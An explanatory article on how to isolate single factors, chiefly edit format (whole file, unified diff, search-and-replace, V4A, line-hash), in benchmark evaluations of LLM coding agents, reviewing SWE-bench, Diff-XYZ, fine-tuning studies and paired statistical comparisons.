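# Isolating the effect of one factor, such as edit format, in evaluations of coding agents

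## How a coding agent earns its score, and what it means to isolate one factor

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it search, edit and run code. Given a bug report in ordinary prose, it returns a change to the code. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. The usual score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's change passes the benchmark's tests.

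A coding agent's score reflects both the model and the program around it, called the harness (many papers say "scaffold"). The harness writes the prompt, supplies the tools, turns the model's text into edits on disk, trims the conversation when it grows too long and decides when to stop. Two agents with different scores usually differ in several of these ways, and their scores alone don't show which difference mattered. To find out whether models edit code better with diffs or with search-and-replace blocks, a team has to change the notation and keep everything else the same. This is hard because each notation comes with its own instructions, parser and error messages.

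### One task, from issue to grade

Django, a Python web framework, has a development server that restarts whenever a source file changes. One minor issue in its tracker was that the restart dropped any `-X` options the developer had started Python with. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave this issue to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, three times each, as one of 100 tasks.

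Their harness was mini-SWE-agent, which is deliberately minimal and has a command shell as its only tool. It builds a prompt from the issue text and some general instructions and sends it to the model. The model replies with a shell command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This cycle is called the agent loop. The models in the study mostly worked in the same order. They searched the codebase for the relevant function, wrote a script to reproduce the problem, edited the code, reran the script and submitted.

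Each attempt could take at most 250 steps, and each command at most 300 seconds. The default spending cap was $3 per attempt, but in pilot runs the agent reached it on some complex tasks before submitting anything, so Jiang and colleagues raised it to $5. After that, none of the 900 attempts ended at a limit. With a $3 cap, some attempts would have failed because they ran out of budget, and the resolve rate would not have distinguished them from other failures.

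A separate evaluation service grades the agent's patch. It applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository as it stood before the human fix, adds the tests that Django's developers wrote for their own fix, and runs the test files containing them. Some tests in these files failed before the human fix and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass. If any of these tests fails, the whole attempt fails. The agent can't see the tests that came with the human fix while it works, but it can read and run the older tests already in its copy of the repository.

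In one of its three attempts at the Django issue, Gemini wrote a change that passed its own reproduction script but failed the grading. The change gave the option to the new process as two list items, `-X` and its value, which Python accepts, but the hidden test expected a single string containing both. Jiang and colleagues attribute 40 of their 243 failures (16.5%) to causes like this, where a plausible fix failed because of a rigid assertion or an undocumented requirement.

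A factor is anything in such a run that a researcher can set to different values. The main ones, roughly in the order in which they come into play:

| Point in the run | Factor | What a researcher could change |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | Model | Which language model, with what settings |
| Finding the code | Retrieval | Files supplied in advance, or searches the model runs itself |
| Every action | Action space | The tools, with their instructions, checks and error messages |
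| Writing the change | Edit format | Whole file, diff, search-and-replace block |
| As the conversation grows | Context handling | Keep everything, drop old output, or summarize it |
| Stopping | Time and turn limits | Steps, seconds per command, dollars per attempt |
| After the run | Grading environment | Machine, installed packages, choice of tests |

People tend to name only the first of these when they publish scores. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that readers take the score as a fact about the model, when the harness determines nearly everything between the prompt and the final patch, including how to parse a reply and when to retry.

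### The benchmarks

The Django issue comes from the SWE-bench family. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python repositories. They kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, changed the test files and made at least one failing test pass.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 of these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable selection, after human reviewers had screened out unclear issues and unfair tests. Most of the controlled experiments on coding agents use it or a sample of it. OpenAI has since stopped using it. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had material flaws in the tests or the description. The share across all 500 should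 be lower, because the audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks from public and private repositories. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the pass rate of frontier models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Terminal-Bench uses command-line jobs, such as building a program or configuring a server, and checks the state in which the agent leaves the machine.

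Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different grading environments. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI reports scores on the 484 of 500 tasks that it could validate on its own machines, and warns that the harness changed significantly in February 2026. SWE-bench's full leaderboard mixes simple agent loops with systems that make many attempts and review them, so its maintainers run a separate bash-only comparison for people interested in the models themselves.

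### How far real harnesses differ

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares 13 open-source coding agents on 12 dimensions, based on the source code of a fixed version of each. The number of tools the model can call ranges from zero to 37. The agents respond in seven different ways when a conversation outgrows the model's context window, including crashing, as mini-SWE-agent does.

Retrieval shows the spread best. Eight of the 13 agents, among them SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI and mini-SWE-agent, leave the finding of code largely to the model: it gets text-search commands such as `grep` and works out for itself what to look for. The harness has no understanding of the code and only passes results back. The other five build some such understanding in advance or step by step:

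- Aider draws a graph of which files refer to which, and ranks them with PageRank, the algorithm Google devised for web pages. The model receives this map but cannot open a file by itself. The user picks the files.
- Agentless runs a fixed series of model calls that narrow from files to classes and functions and then to lines. Each call sees only what the previous one picked out.
- AutoCodeRover parses the code, so that the model can ask for a class or method by name. If failing tests are available, it also ranks methods by how often failing tests execute them compared with passing ones, and shows the model the top five.
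- Moatless Tools adds a search by meaning, which compares numerical representations of code and query.
- Prometheus loads the parsed repository into a graph database and gives the model 11 tools for exploring it.

On the Django issue, mini-SWE-agent leaves the model to search for a word like "autoreload", Agentless takes the model through a list of files, and Aider relies on the user to have already opened the right file. A failure to find the code would therefore be the model's fault in mini-SWE-agent, arguably the pipeline's in Agentless, and the user's in Aider.

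Rombaut also noticed that harnesses that dictate the order of the steps tend to build their own code search, while those that let the model choose its next action tend to rely on shell commands. Comparing Agentless with SWE-agent therefore cannot isolate the effect of retrieval, because the loop, the tools and the edit format also differ. Rombaut ran no benchmarks, largely for this reason, so the survey does not show which kind of search works better. It also leaves out products whose code was not open to inspection, such as Claude Code and Cursor.

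### One change in five notations

Edit formats vary less than retrieval does, but enough to matter. Suppose a file `price.py` has a bug that produces a negative total when the discount is larger than the bill.

```python
def total(prices, discount):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    return subtotal - discount
```

The repair is to stop the result at zero. In whole-file format the model writes everything out again:

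```python
def total(prices, discount):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    return max(subtotal - discount, 0)
```

This is trivial with three lines, but with a thousand the model must copy 999 of them without error and use output tokens on each.

A unified diff, the format of `git diff`, shows only the neighbourhood of the change:

```diff
--- a/price.py
+++ b/price.py
@@ -1,3 +1,3 @@
 def total(prices, discount):
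     subtotal = sum(prices)
-    return subtotal - discount
+    return max(subtotal - discount, 0)
```

Here the model has to reproduce the removed line and the unchanged lines around it, with the right marker before each. It also has to calculate the numbers in the line that starts with `@@`, which states where the passage begins and how many lines it has before and after the change. The model must write those counts before it writes the passage.

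A search-and-replace block drops the arithmetic:

```
price.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return subtotal - discount
=======
    return max(subtotal - discount, 0)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

In exact string replacement, the old text has to match the file exactly, including indentation, and it should occur only once, or it will be unclear which occurrence to change. This format has become the most common choice. Five of Rombaut's 13 agents use it, counting Codex CLI's patch tool, as Rombaut does.

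OpenAI's patch format, V4A, sits between the two:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: price.py
@@ def total(prices, discount):
     subtotal = sum(prices)
-    return subtotal - discount
+    return max(subtotal - discount, 0)
*** End Patch
```

One edit format keeps the plus and minus signs of a diff but locates the change by quoted code, such as the name of the enclosing function, so the model needs no line numbers, only the opening and closing markers. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov et al., 2025), a benchmark for edit formats alone, notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on this format. A model's previous training on a format can therefore affect its results as much as the format's design.

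A line-hash edit needs help from the harness at an earlier stage. When the model reads the file, the harness labels every line with its number and a short code computed from its content (the codes here are invented):

```
1:a3| def total(prices, discount):
2:7f|     subtotal = sum(prices)
3:c1|     return subtotal - discount
```

The model then names the label and gives the new text:

```
replace 3:c1
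    return max(subtotal - discount, 0)
```

It copies only the label, not the old code. If the line has changed since the model read it, the label no longer matches and the harness can refuse the edit. This format is awkward for an experimenter because it changes what the model reads as well as what it writes.

### Three ways for a patch to fail

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure, a distinction they credit to an earlier study of SWE-bench by Wang, Pradel and Liu. A patch can be malformed, as the diff above would be if its header specified four lines but only three followed. It can be well formed but fail to apply, for instance because the model wrote `sum(price)` in a context line where the file has `sum(prices)`. Or it can apply but not fix the issue. For example, `abs(subtotal - discount)` would remove negative totals but charge customers whenever the discount exceeded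 the subtotal.

The choice of edit format changes how an agent fails, but the resolve rate scores every failure as zero. A whole file nearly always applies because it overwrites what was there, but a line lost in copying then becomes a silent bug, where a diff might have produced an error message.

Early results show that the resolve rate alone can hide differences in how well models write patches. Jimenez and colleagues had models write a patch in a single reply, with no chance to correct it, and reported how many patches applied as well as how many resolved the issue. Claude 2's patches applied on 43.07% of tasks and resolved 1.97%, so more than half of its attempts failed before any test could check the fix. SWE-Llama 13b, a smaller model that the team had trained on this task, wrote patches that applied more often, on 53.62% of tasks, but resolved only 0.70%. Claude 2 therefore had the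 higher resolve rate even though it was worse at writing patches that applied. The apply rate also doesn't distinguish malformed patches from those that do not match the file.

In an agent loop, a rejected edit is no longer final, because the model reads the error and tries again. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), a benchmark of newer issues, SWE-agent with GPT-4.1 produced patches that applied on 95.00% of tasks in the smaller "Lite" set and resolved 16.33%. Jiang and colleagues traced only 4 of their 243 failures to implementation and execution, the stage that includes trouble with editing. Their models did run into fragile edits, but got around them with retries or small Python scripts. Edit format can still matter in an agent loop. Jiang and colleagues' harness had no dedicated edit tool that could cause problems, and retries use turns and money even when the task succeeds, so a poor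 format may raise an agent's costs well before it lowers the resolve rate.

A patch can pass the tests without fixing the issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They found that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request modified. When they ran all the developers' tests, an average of 7.8% of the "solved" patches failed. From these results and a manual check of a sample, they estimated that the agents' resolve rates were about six percentage points too high.

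Such errors can affect one side of a comparison more than the other. The agent LearnByInteract led OpenHands by 7.2 points, but when Wang and colleagues set aside every patch that behaved differently from the human one, the lead shrank to 2.2 points. That standard is severe, since different behaviour is often harmless. Of the 77 such patches they inspected, they judged 22 certainly wrong and could not decide on 51. Still, the result shows that a gap of a few points between two conditions can depend on how strict the tests are.

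### The vocabulary of a controlled comparison

Jimenez and colleagues also ran two small experiments that show what it takes to isolate a factor. In both, they gave the model the files that the human fix had changed, so it didn't have to find them. One was an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and keeps the rest. When they cut the files down to the lines that needed editing, plus 15 lines on either side, Claude 2's resolve rate rose from 4.8% to 5.9%, apparently because the extra code had been a distraction.

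The other experiment changed the edit format. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of tasks when it wrote patches and 2.2% when it rewrote whole files. But rewriting whole files also makes answers far longer, which gives a model more room for error. Length is therefore a possible confound, meaning a second difference between the conditions that could also explain the result. To check this, the team looked at only the half of the tasks with shorter inputs, and patches still did better, at 7.8% against 3.9% for whole files. That makes length a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a whole file is longer than a patch even when the file is short. Whether length should count as a confound depends on the question. Someone studying how models represent changes would want to remove its effect, but a developer choosing a format would not, because longer answers are part of what comes with rewriting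 whole files.

Suppose now that a team runs one model on 100 tasks, once with unified diffs and once with search-and-replace blocks, and that the harness is otherwise identical. Diffs resolve 53 tasks and search-and-replace resolves 63. Since both conditions ran on the same tasks, the team can make a paired comparison and look at the outcomes task by task:

| | Search-and-replace passes | Search-and-replace fails |
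|---|---|---|
| **Diff passes** | 50 | 3 |
| **Diff fails** | 13 | 34 |

The format made no difference on 84 tasks, which were either easy enough to solve with both formats or too hard to solve with either. These tasks don't show which format is better, so the McNemar test uses only the other 16. If the formats were equally good, each of these 16 would be a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 3 would come up about 2% of the time. An unpaired test comparing 53 out of 100 with 63 out of 100 would put the chance of a difference at least that large at about 15%, and the team might have dismissed a real effect.

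The scores alone do not determine this probability. If the two conditions had disagreed on 50 tasks, 30 one way and 20 the other, the totals could still have been 53 and 63, but the probability would have been about 20% instead of 2%. Readers therefore cannot check the comparison when a paper reports only the two resolve rates. Some disagreement would appear even if the team ran the same format twice, because agents vary from run to run, which is why Jiang and colleagues ran every task three times per model. The test also cannot detect confounds, so the result would still be 2% if the search-and-replace tool also had the more helpful error messages.

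The last term is interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Suppose the team repeats the experiment with a second model, and its score drops from 48 tasks with diffs to 44 with search-and-replace. Averaged over the two models, the switch gains three tasks, but neither model's score changed by that amount. Harness builders seem to expect something like this. Aider selects one of 13 edit formats according to the model, and OpenCode chooses between string replacement and a patch on the same basis. These are design decisions and not measurements, but if they are right, an experiment on a single model cannot show which edit format is best in general.

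## Single-step tests that fix the context and change only the edit format

The simplest way to keep retrieval, tools and turn limits from affecting a comparison of edit formats is to leave them out. In a single-step test, the model gets one prompt with all the code it needs and sends one reply, which a program checks. The model can't search for anything or retry after an error. Glukhov and colleagues built Diff-XYZ for this kind of test.

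### One equation with three unknowns

The benchmark has 1,000 edits from real commits to 891 open-source repositories, with 200 edits each in Python, JavaScript, Java, Kotlin and Rust. Every edit changes a single file, usually 40 to 1,000 lines long. Half of the edits change one passage and half change several. Only 188 count as large, meaning more than about 24 changed lines.

Each item consists of the old code, the new code and the diff between them. Glukhov and colleagues treat these as an equation, new code − old code = diff, and get three tasks by hiding one part at a time:

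- In *apply*, the model gets the old code and the diff, and writes the new code.
- In *anti-apply*, it gets the new code and the diff, and writes the old code.
- In *diff generation*, it gets both versions of the code and writes the diff.

For the discount bug in `price.py`, diff generation would show the model the function before the fix, with `return subtotal - discount`, and after it, with `return max(subtotal - discount, 0)`. The model only has to write the diff between the two versions. It can't fail by choosing the wrong repair, because it doesn't have to notice that totals can go negative or think of using `max`.

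In apply and anti-apply, the grader removes blank lines and compares the model's code with the true code. The main score is exact match, the share of edits for which the two are identical. In diff generation, a change can have several valid diffs because they can quote different amounts of context, so the grader applies the model's diff to the old code and checks whether the result matches the new code. It also scores the added and removed lines separately using F1, whether or not the patch applies. F1 combines the share of the model's lines that are correct with the share of the correct lines that it wrote. A model that wrote the correct minus and plus lines for `price.py` but misquoted a context line as `sum(price)` would get a perfect F1 score but zero for exact match.

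Glukhov and colleagues' grading favours the unified diff by almost always ignoring the numbers in its `@@` headers, which they regard as hard for a model to write in advance. The grader uses the line number only when it needs to choose between identical passages, which happens in under 1% of the edits. A diff with a miscounted header can therefore still score even though a standard patch tool might reject it, so the benchmark leaves out some failures that could occur in practice.

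### Scores by format

Glukhov and colleagues compared the unified diff with search-and-replace and with two variants of the unified diff. One variant replaces the numbers in the header with dots (`@@ ... @@`). The other keeps the numbers but writes `ADD`, `DEL` and `CON` (for context) at the start of each line in place of plus, minus and space. These are the exact-match scores on diff generation:

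| Model | Unified diff | Without header numbers | With word markers | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
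| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Search-and-replace clearly wins for nine of the eleven models. The exceptions are the smallest Qwen, which fails at everything, and GPT-4.1-nano, for which the order is reversed. This is a large interaction in the sense of the previous section. Switching from unified diff to search-and-replace raises GPT-4o's score by 32 points and lowers GPT-4.1-nano's by 43.

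In the paper's table, the 7B model rises from 0.06 to 0.28 and the 1.5B model from 0.00 to 0.20. These gains are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that smaller open models benefit little from any choice of format. The claim is true only in the sense that 0.28 would still be too low to rely on.

The line scores help explain the gaps. GPT-4o's F1 on added lines was almost the same with unified diffs (0.90) and search-and-replace (0.91), so it wrote the right new code either way. With unified diffs, however, it often failed to surround that code with context that matched the file. GPT-4.1-nano's F1 on added lines fell from 0.82 to 0.08 with search-and-replace, which suggests that most of its replies were not search-and-replace blocks. Yet on the apply task, where it only had to read the format, it did better with search-and-replace (0.54) than with unified diffs (0.37).

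The gap between reading and writing diffs is even larger for the variant with word markers. GPT-4.1 applied these diffs about as accurately as ordinary ones (0.91 against 0.90) but produced a correct one only 8% of the time. The two notations contain the same information, so the logic of the format can't explain the difficulty. Glukhov and colleagues had expected the words to help small models, since a plus or minus sign can be mistaken for code, but concluded that the extra verbosity made the task harder. The models may also have reverted to the more familiar notation.

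The result for the variant without header numbers is similarly hard to interpret. The grader ignores those numbers almost everywhere, so omitting them should not have lowered scores, but GPT-4.1 lost 12 points and GPT-4o lost 11. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that writing the numbers may help a model keep its passages in file order, or that the dotted header may be too rare in the model's training data, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

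All of these models were available in 2025, and they gave one reply per prompt, without a reasoning phase. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes in every column, so the table is better evidence that format effects differ between models than of how large those effects are now. Glukhov and colleagues leave open whether the scores predict anything about complete agents.

### The prompt is part of the format

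Unless a model learned an edit format in training, the prompt has to describe it, and that description can itself affect the result. Glukhov and colleagues measured this effect for the unified diff by running each task with two system prompts. One said only "You are a helpful assistant," and the other added a short specification of the format.

On diff generation, the specification raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.34 to 0.76 and GPT-4.1-mini's from 0.12 to 0.60. Without it, more than half of GPT-4.1's replies were in V4A, OpenAI's own patch format, which the grader could not read as a unified diff. GPT-4o hardly changed (0.37 to 0.38), and Gemini 2.5 Flash got slightly worse. A test using only the bare prompt would therefore have ranked GPT-4o slightly above GPT-4.1, which scores twice as high as GPT-4o when both are given the specification.

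On the apply task, the same specification lowered GPT-4.1's score from 0.92 to 0.81 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.70 to 0.05. The task requires code, but given the specification, which describes diffs, GPT-4.1 answered with a diff on more than 10% of the items. It got those items right under the bare prompt.

The comparison of the four formats used a third prompt, which contained a description and one worked example. For the unified diff, only the prompt changed, since the model, items and format were the same as before. GPT-4.1-nano's score on diff generation rose from 0.21 to 0.50, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on anti-apply fell from 0.81 to 0.34. These changes are as large as most of the differences between formats in the table.

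No prompt is neutral between edit formats. Giving each format a description and one example equalises the amount of help, but a model that has written thousands of unified diffs needs less help than one using `ADD` and `DEL` for the first time. An experimenter could tune the prompt for each format separately and compare the best results. That would suit a developer who wants to choose a format, but the experimenter would also have to keep the tuning effort equal across formats.

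Even small errors in the instructions can matter. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1 gives an example of Aider's search-and-replace format with the angle brackets reversed, so the opening marker has `>>>>>>>` instead of `<<<<<<<`. A model that copied the example exactly would produce blocks that a strict parser for Aider's format rejects.

### Familiarity from training

According to the same guide, GPT-4.1 was trained extensively on V4A but also did well with search-and-replace and a pseudo-XML format. OpenAI points out that these two formats use no line numbers and give both the exact old code and the exact new code, with clear delimiters between them. This may explain why search-and-replace is easy to write. But V4A has no line numbers either, so GPT-4.1's training could have prepared it better for search-and-replace than for unified diffs. Diff-XYZ did not test V4A, though doing so would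 have been the obvious way to see how much that training helps.

Companies still train models on particular formats. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* strongly recommends its own patch tool because the model was trained to excel at that format. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz of the code editor Cursor report that OpenAI trains its models to edit with patches and Anthropic trains its models to edit by string replacement. They add, without giving figures, that either company's models can use both tools but use more reasoning tokens and make more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. If they are right, an experiment that runs one company's model with both formats partly measures which format the company chose to train it on.

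*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a case in which the problem was worse in newer models. The harness Pi has an edit tool that accepts a list of replacements, each with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added a made-up third field, such as `requireUnique`, and Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models did not do this. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte.

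Ronacher suspects that Anthropic now trains its models in a harness much like Claude Code, its own coding agent, whose edit tool has a flatter structure and silently discards unknown fields. A model could then add such fields in training without being penalised. Outsiders can't check this, because the models and the harness are both closed. When Ronacher continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 made the error about 20% of the time. A fresh single-turn request to edit a file did not reproduce it at all, so a single-step benchmark like Diff-XYZ would have missed it.

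### Training one copy of a model for each format

Researchers can reduce the advantage of the familiar format by fine-tuning, or further training, several copies of the same model on the same edits, with each copy learning a different format. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Diff or Not to Diff?* with three open models: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

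They define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff takes the old code C and the new code C′ and returns a description of the change. Patch takes the old code and the description and has to return the new code:

Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′

Whole-file format is the special case in which the description is C′ itself. Cheng and colleagues took one set of training examples, each with an instruction, the old code and the new code. They converted the answers with each format's Diff function and trained one copy of the model per format. Unlike in Diff-XYZ, the model does not see the new code when it is tested. It gets the old code with an instruction, a set of unit tests or an error report, and must work out the change as well as write it down. Tests then check whether the patched program is correct.

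The team used four Python benchmarks with about 700 tasks in all. One of them, Aider's coding exercises, allows a second attempt after a test failure and so yields two scores. The table gives the average of the five scores, in percent:

| Format | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | DeepSeek 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.07 | 63.89 | 52.21 |
| Unified diff, placed by line number | 33.15 | 41.95 | 26.46 |
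| The same, with numbered lines in the input | 37.66 | 48.54 | 29.87 |
| Blocks of lines, placed by quoted code | 54.43 | 62.16 | 48.92 |
| Whole functions, placed by quoted code | 57.32 | 64.89 | 50.79 |

The unified diff does badly here even though the models had been trained on it, probably because of the patch tool. Cheng and colleagues wrote a tool that places edits by line number alone and skips the usual check that the quoted lines match the file. If the model gets a number wrong, the tool overwrites the wrong lines without reporting an error. Nearly all of these patches applied, but a linter, which scans code for errors, found heavy damage afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues ignored the line numbers and placed edits by matching the quoted text. The two sets of scores do not contradict each other, because the studies applied unified diffs in different ways.

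A side experiment on the 7B model separates the effect of placement from that of notation. The unified diff placed by line number averaged 33.15%. Keeping the notation of pluses, minuses and context lines but placing each passage by its quoted text raised the average to 45.13%, and writing the same passages as search-and-replace blocks raised it to 55.90%. The first step doesn't isolate placement perfectly, because the text-placed version also adds context lines until the passage is unique in the file. The second step changes only the notation, keeping the anchors, the training edits and the way of finding the passage the same, and the average rises by almost 11 points. Diff-XYZ found an effect in the same direction, but here the model had been trained equally on both notations. Cheng and colleagues think the unchanged lines scattered among the changed ones confuse the model.

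Line numbers can work in some designs. Showing them in the input helped all three models, and line-hash edits build similar help into the file view. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the numbered patches that Microsoft chose for Copilot's inline suggestions. The model sees numbered lines, and every patch must delete at least one existing line, so a patch that only inserts code has to delete a line and write it back. In preliminary experiments, this requirement reduced off-by-one errors. In a live test, the new system produced 58.93% fewer output tokens than its predecessor, but Microsoft had also rewritten the prompt and merged two models into one, so it is unknown how much of the reduction came from the format.

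Rewriting whole functions scores closest to rewriting whole files among the formats in the table. It scores higher than whole files for both Qwen models, by 0.25 and 1.00 points, and 1.42 points lower for DeepSeek. These margins are too small to rank the two formats. The paper reports one result per format, with no spread over repeated training runs, and each result comes from the checkpoint with the best average accuracy, apparently on the same benchmarks. Results with other training data support the broader order. On a second Python dataset, the 7B model again scored about the same with functions (52.49%) as with whole files (51.83%), and far lower with unified diffs.

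### Cost, and a format the model chooses

If whole functions only match whole files in accuracy, the case for them depends on whether they shorten the output or save time. Short code leaves little to save, because the quoted lines that mark where an edit goes can be as long as the code itself. On average, blocks of lines took even longer than whole files to produce something an editor could display, although an editor can show a diff once its first passage is complete and must wait for the end of a whole file.

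The savings appear on longer inputs. Cheng and colleagues looked separately at 80 tasks with more than 300 tokens of code, again with the 7B model:

| Format | Tasks solved | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 39.75% | 648 |
| Blocks of lines | 33.75% | 613 |
| Whole functions | 40.75% | 547 |
| Whole functions or whole file, chosen by the model | 40.69% | 482 |

The last row uses AdaEdit, the team's adaptive method. For each training example, a script writes the answer both as a diff and as a whole file, counts the tokens and keeps the shorter version. The model learns to begin its reply with a label, `python` or `diff`, and to continue in that format. When the diffs were made of whole functions, the diff was shorter in only 19% of the main training examples, a sign of how short those examples were. The trained models picked the shorter format more than 90% of the time. On these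 80 tasks, the saving over whole files is about 26%, a little below the "over 30%" that the abstract gives for long code.

Cheng and colleagues also prompted larger models to make this choice, giving them a description of one of the team's formats and a single example. GPT-5 chose the cheaper format 57% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced no valid edit in 58% of cases, mostly because it wrote ordinary unified diffs instead of the format in the prompt. The team takes this as evidence that models have no innate ability to tell which format is cheaper. The results also show how unequal a comparison between a trained and an untrained format can be, even for a strong model.

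### A larger gap in Dart

Andrejev (2026), in *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, found a far bigger advantage for whole files. The study covers Dart, the language of the app framework Flutter, and uses two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B and a 100-million-parameter model that Andrejev trained from scratch. Andrejev trained one copy of each model to write the complete file and another to make up to 20 search-and-replace edits in sequence, with the updated file shown before each edit.

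On about 1,790 held-out tasks, the from-scratch model produced code that passed Dart's static analyser 80.2% of the time with whole files and 34.7% with edits. For Qwen the figures were 90.0% and 50.1%. The analyser checks only whether the code is well formed, which is a weaker standard than tests. But on tasks where both versions passed, a language model that did not know which was which rated the whole files higher for correctness and for meeting the request.

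Few of the failures came from edits that could not be applied. More than 80% of the edit sequences ended normally, and these contained most of the failures. Andrejev traced a large share of them to the patch tool's rule of changing the first occurrence when the search text appeared more than once in the file. Among sequences that ended normally, the from-scratch model passed 57.0% of the time when every search text matched only once, and 12.3% when at least one matched more than once. Qwen's pass rates were 80.0% and 17.5%. A tool that refused ambiguous edits would have made many of these silent errors visible, though in a test without feedback they would still have been failures.

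Even a strong model can run into this kind of ambiguity. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) reports a test that uses no model. It takes edits already known to be correct, writes them in each format, applies them and counts the tokens. Search-and-replace failed on 11 of these edits, every time because the search text matched more than one place and the tool took the first. Unified diffs avoided the problem by using line numbers, but needed 17% to 64% more tokens than the format the paper proposes. Such a test measures a format's minimum token use and failures, before any mistakes by the model.

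To see how much of the gap in Dart was due to such mishaps, Andrejev selected the tasks on which the edit sequence had ended normally without an ambiguous match. On these tasks, the advantage of whole files shrank from 45.5 to 24.9 points for the from-scratch model and from 39.9 to 12.4 for Qwen. (Andrejev writes that the gap grows, but the paper's tables show it shrinking.) This selection favors edits, because it drops tasks on which edits went wrong but keeps those on which whole files did. Since a gap of at least 12 points remains, whole files were probably better here for reasons beyond the patch tool.

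The notation was not necessarily the reason, because the edit condition also required several replies instead of one, with a written description of every step. It had ten times as much training data (50 million tokens versus 5 million) because each example breaks up into many steps. The learning rate for the whole-file copy of Qwen also failed to fall as planned. Andrejev discloses both the data gap and the learning-rate problem, and argues plausibly that they strengthen the result if anything, since the format with less data won. A more serious limitation is that both models worked with a maximum of 1,024 tokens. Files that short take few tokens to copy and leave little room for copying errors, so the experiment tested the whole-file format under the conditions that suit it best.

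Edits did best on tasks that needed only a few of them, such as refactoring. Andrejev calls this "task locality" and proposes it as the basis for choosing a format. The idea is reasonable and fits well with AdaEdit. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Andrejev measures locality by the number of edits the model made, and a model also makes more edits when it is failing at the task.

Larger models can also do better with whole files. In *AiXapply*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a source file and a finished snippet of changed code, and had it merge the two in a single reply. It succeeded in 56.0% of cases with unified diffs, 74.9% with search-and-replace and 91.6% with whole files, taking an average of 14, 28 and 109 seconds respectively. The test set slightly favours whole files because the team discarded examples that DeepSeek-V3.2 and two other models mostly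 failed to solve in that format, but this removed only 2.4% of the examples. A 4B model that the team trained only for merging was much faster with whole files, taking 1.45 seconds, and succeeded in 93.8% of cases.

### What fine-tuning makes equal

Fine-tuning gives each copy of a model practice in its own format and removes the need for long instructions in the prompt, but it doesn't give the formats the same starting point. A whole file is ordinary code, and a code model has been trained on a great deal of that before fine-tuning begins. Andrejev's from-scratch model had been trained on little besides Dart source and English text, so it started out familiar with Dart files but not with unified diffs. Cheng and colleagues similarly explain the success of whole functions by their closer resemblance to the well-formed code in pretraining than scattered lines have. If they are right, their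 results partly reflect familiarity that survived the fine-tuning.

The amount of training is also hard to equalise across formats. The same thousand edits use many more tokens as whole files than as diffs, and most of the whole-file tokens are copied from the original code. Andrejev's sequences of edits use even more tokens. A researcher can match the number of examples or the number of tokens, but usually not both.

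Some of the disagreement with Diff-XYZ comes from the choice of formats rather than from training. Diff-XYZ did not include whole files in its comparison, so search-and-replace could win there without competing against the format that did best in Dart. Its apply task gives a rough idea of how whole files would have done, because the model writes out the complete new file from a change it is given. With search-and-replace diffs as input, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.75 on that task, against 0.28 when it had to write such a diff itself. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.97 and 0.94. Whole files would thus probably have beaten search-and-replace easily for the small model and barely for the strong one, which would fit the results in Dart. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap of 17 points is a reason not to treat this as a rule.

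A model that has to work out a repair itself may do better when it writes out the whole function, because it produces the surrounding logic as it goes. Diff-XYZ can't measure this benefit because its prompts already contain the repair.

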